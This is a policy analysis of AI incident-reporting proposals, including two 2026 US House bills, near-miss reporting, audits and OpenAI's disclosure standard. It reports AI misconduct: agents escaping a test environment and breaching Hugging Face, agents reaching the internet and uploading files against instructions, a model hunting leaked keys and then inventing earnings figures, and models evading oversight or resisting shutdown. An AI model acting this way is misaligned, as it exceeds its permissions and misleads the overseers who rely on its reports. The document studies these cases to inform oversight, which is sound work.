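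Reporting systems can miss most of the harm they are meant to record, as they do in medicine. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. At that rate, if 1,000 patients had a bad reaction, regulators would hear about 60 of them. Doctors are busy, and they often can't tell whether the drug or the disease caused a symptom. Similarly, victims of AI-written fraud often can't tell whether AI was involved.

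American makers of medical devices must report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now receives more than two million device reports a year, far too many to investigate individually. For medicines, the FDA uses a system called Sentinel, in which insurers and health-care organisations keep patients' records on their own computers, run the agency's queries on them and return totals. AI developers could similarly keep their own logs, run a government institute's queries on them and return totals.

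Under-reporting is common in cybersecurity as well. The FBI spent seven months secretly inside the network of the Hive ransomware group, which let it compare Hive's victims with those who had come forward. In January 2023 the bureau's director said that only about 20 per cent had contacted law enforcement. By then Congress had passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty depends on detailed rules from the cybersecurity agency CISA, whose 2024 draft covered an estimated 316,000 organisations. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them. An AI reporting law that leaves its main definitions to an agency could be delayed in the same way.

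### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting requirements on how much an event could change the government's understanding of the risks. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and failures of safety or security. The initial reports could be short, and governments could use the narrow definitions in today's laws only for more burdensome disclosures.

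A bipartisan bill in Congress would go part of the way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, under the same conditions as in California's law

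Unlike the state laws, the bill would make developers report loss of control or a theft of weights even if nobody was hurt. They would have to report to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in the same department as CAISI, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. If lives were in imminent danger, developers would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

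The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have counted as loss of control. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. Reporting might have helped more in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that also counted, the Commerce Department could have learned of the problem about six weeks before the breach.

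But the bill does not define "loss of control". An agent that sends one unwanted email has arguably escaped its user's control, so a cautious company might report thousands of such events and a less cautious one none. California's requirement of death or injury excludes too much, but it is easier to apply.

The definition would also cover little misuse of released models. The espionage campaign that used Claude would probably not qualify, because people remained in control of the model and nobody stole its weights.

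The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require reports in more situations. Developers would report attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, credible attempts to steal weights, and abilities that could seriously help with cyber-attacks or weapons. They would also report evidence that a model could, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research. The espionage campaign might well qualify because it revealed a dangerous hacking ability, and the report would have to name any known or suspected attacker.

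| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations | Those the Commerce Secretary designates |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days, or less for imminent or continuing danger |
| Recipient | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Near misses | Only if they meet the definition above | Some |
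| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation, per day | $2 million per violation, per day |

Neither bill was close to becoming law in the latest available records. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, was still awaiting action in House committees on 9 September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The other bill, which had a single Republican sponsor, was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee on 20 July, where it had been since 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

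Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's main sponsor, earlier worked with Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would at least let state attorneys general sign up to receive the federal reports.

### Confidential reports of near misses

The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover near misses in which only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented serious harm. An incident close to this kind of near miss occurred in July 2026, when a volunteer stopped one of UK AISI's agents from compromising a software project. If the developer's own safeguards had stopped the attack, the near-miss provision would not apply. This exclusion would keep the number of reports down, although aviation has learned a lot from cases in which the safeguards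 worked.

To encourage candour, the bill would exempt reports from public disclosure and stop courts and agencies from using them as evidence against the developer. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from other records.

The protection may go too far. No government could use a report to regulate the company that sent it, but officials could use it to prevent a risk to public safety. Suppose a developer reports that its filter keeps letting through instructions for a nerve agent. An order to withdraw the model would both regulate the developer and protect the public, and the bill does not settle which rule would apply. Protecting a pilot who makes an honest mistake, as aviation does, is easier to justify than protecting a large company that keeps selling a dangerous product.

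### Regular reports on internal use

California already requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send similar summaries to the Commerce Department at least every three months, unless the department agreed to another schedule. It would cover developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A heavily funded company with few customers could therefore fall under the federal rule without meeting California's $500 million revenue threshold.

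Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and similar organisations that regular reports save time and reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. The reports would also help institutes monitor released models. If an institute knew in March what a company's internal agents could do, it would have time to prepare tests before the company released them to the public in June.

However, these summaries could describe a company's most valuable secrets, including products its competitors do not know about. A developer might also write them so cautiously that officials would learn very little. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks behind the assessments.

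### Statistics on use

An institute could ask every developer for the same figures each quarter, such as how many accounts its software flagged for fraud and how many cases its staff confirmed. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop's proposal for interconnected monitoring would need this kind of information. Developers could keep users' conversations and report only totals, as insurers do for the FDA.

Test attacks could help correct these figures for differences in how hard companies look for misuse. Suppose developers A and B have the same number of users, and A confirms 500 cases of fraud in a quarter while B confirms 50. The institute then sends 100 simulated fraud attempts through each service, and A catches 80 while B catches 8. If they catch real fraud at the same rates, each had about 625 cases (500 ÷ 0.80 for A and 50 ÷ 0.08 for B), and B confirmed fewer because it caught a smaller share of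 them.

This correction is rough. With only eight catches, the true number for B could plausibly be between about 330 and 1,400, and real fraudsters may be more careful than testers. Comparing corrected counts would still be much better than comparing the uncorrected 500 and 50.

Companies might object that figures broken down by industry or country would help competitors. Neither the reporting section of the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act requires such statistics regularly, although an institute would learn more about everyday misuse from them than from either bill's incident reports.

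### Powers to investigate after an incident

Officials may learn from a short report that something happened but not why. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face breach that were unanswered at first, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, and whether staff had seen similar incidents before. They want agencies to have investigative powers because officials cannot know in advance which details will matter.

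Both bills fall somewhat short of this. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue subpoenas, but only to check whether a company had followed the reporting law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new outside assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident. That assessment could cover the questions about safeguards and staff decisions that OpenAI kept out of METR and Redwood Research's inquiry.

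Developers may respond to an investigation by having lawyers answer every question. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by separating accident investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause of a crash, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI investigator could work the same way, but it would also need the power to make developers preserve records. In the hospital example, the developer deleted the attacker's ordinary conversations before the police called.

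### Sharing reports across borders

Companies usually sell the same model in many countries, so one government may receive a report that another needs. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They argue that the United States would gain safety information at little cost, and they see UK AISI as another source of trusted expertise.

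The article refers to "regulatory authorities", which could be a problem for UK AISI and CAISI because neither is a regulator. A government might also use a foreign company's secrets to help its own industry, or withhold information for strategic reasons. The September 2026 dispute over British access to American models makes this worry hard to dismiss. Allies could start by sharing descriptions of attacks and failed safeguards, without customers' names or details of how a model works. CAISI could then test American models against an attack that the AI Office had learned about from a European company.

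### Independent auditors

Auditors could examine records that a government would rather not hold. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to continually assess whether their risk controls were adequate. This assessment would cover both released and internal models.

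The developer would choose and pay the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill counters this by requiring assessors to be independent of the AI industry and to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. An assessor could also lose its licence if it approved a model whose risks turned out to be poorly controlled. But it would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

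There may also be too few qualified firms. If the bill became law in early 2027 and the department issued its first licence that summer, developers would have until the summer of 2028 to hire an assessor.

### What OpenAI asked for and what it promised

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The monitoring requirement would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not cover how customers use a model after release.

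In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included incident reporting and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Five days later, it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

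On 16 September, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the disclosure standard it had promised after the DseWiki story, along with reports on six incidents. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to a public website despite instructions to use only local files. None of the six appears to meet the injury or catastrophe thresholds in the state laws, so institutes might never have learned of them without these reports.

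Under the standard, any employee can flag a case, and staff who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, go on a slower track, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been on that track. The incidents that matter most to outsiders may therefore have the loosest deadline, although OpenAI can publish an initial notice while it investigates.

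The standard covers misbehavior by models, so it would not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge account or to a fraudster using ChatGPT. It is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track each case goes on. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped the standard would inform shared standards and regulation.

### What wider reporting would cost

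The proposals have different drawbacks. The table is a rough judgement of how serious each would be.

| Proposal | Government sees private conversations | Trade secrets | Too many reports | Motive not to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before harm | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Regular reports on internal use | Low | High | Low | Medium |
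| Statistics on use | Low | Medium | Low | High without test attacks |
| Investigations | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Sharing across borders | Low if names and messages are removed | High | Medium | Low |
| Independent auditors | Low, though auditors may see some | Medium | Low | Low |

Investigators are the most likely to need users' actual words, but they could often start with the offender's account and leave other users' accounts alone. For most other purposes, the developer could describe the attack or write a new request that exposes the same weakness. An institute can use that request to test a filter without knowing who devised the original attack.

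Trade secrets are harder to protect because spies can steal reports that are never published. A government archive describing how to bypass every leading model's safeguards would be a very attractive target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, although the agency found no evidence that they copied any. Having auditors examine sensitive records at the developer's office and send the government only their findings would reduce this risk.

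The number of reports depends heavily on how a reportable incident is defined. The UK AISI-funded search of X found 698 incidents of apparent scheming or related behaviour in six months, from public posts alone. A developer that had to report every attempt by an agent to get round a restriction might find more than that in a week. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. They also suggest that companies send a brief notice first and the details later when a full account would delay repairs.

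The most serious drawback is probably that developers would have an incentive to monitor less, which would undermine the information every other proposal depends on. Both federal bills start the reporting period when a developer knows or reasonably believes that something has happened, so a company that monitors less has less to report. OpenAI's suggestion of compulsory monitoring is a good solution, but lawmakers would need to extend it to released models.

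Compulsory monitoring is expensive. OpenAI said its own improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect established companies by raising costs for new competitors, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. A spending threshold like the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion would exempt most start-ups, but also a small company that removed the safeguards from someone else's open-weight model and sold access to it.
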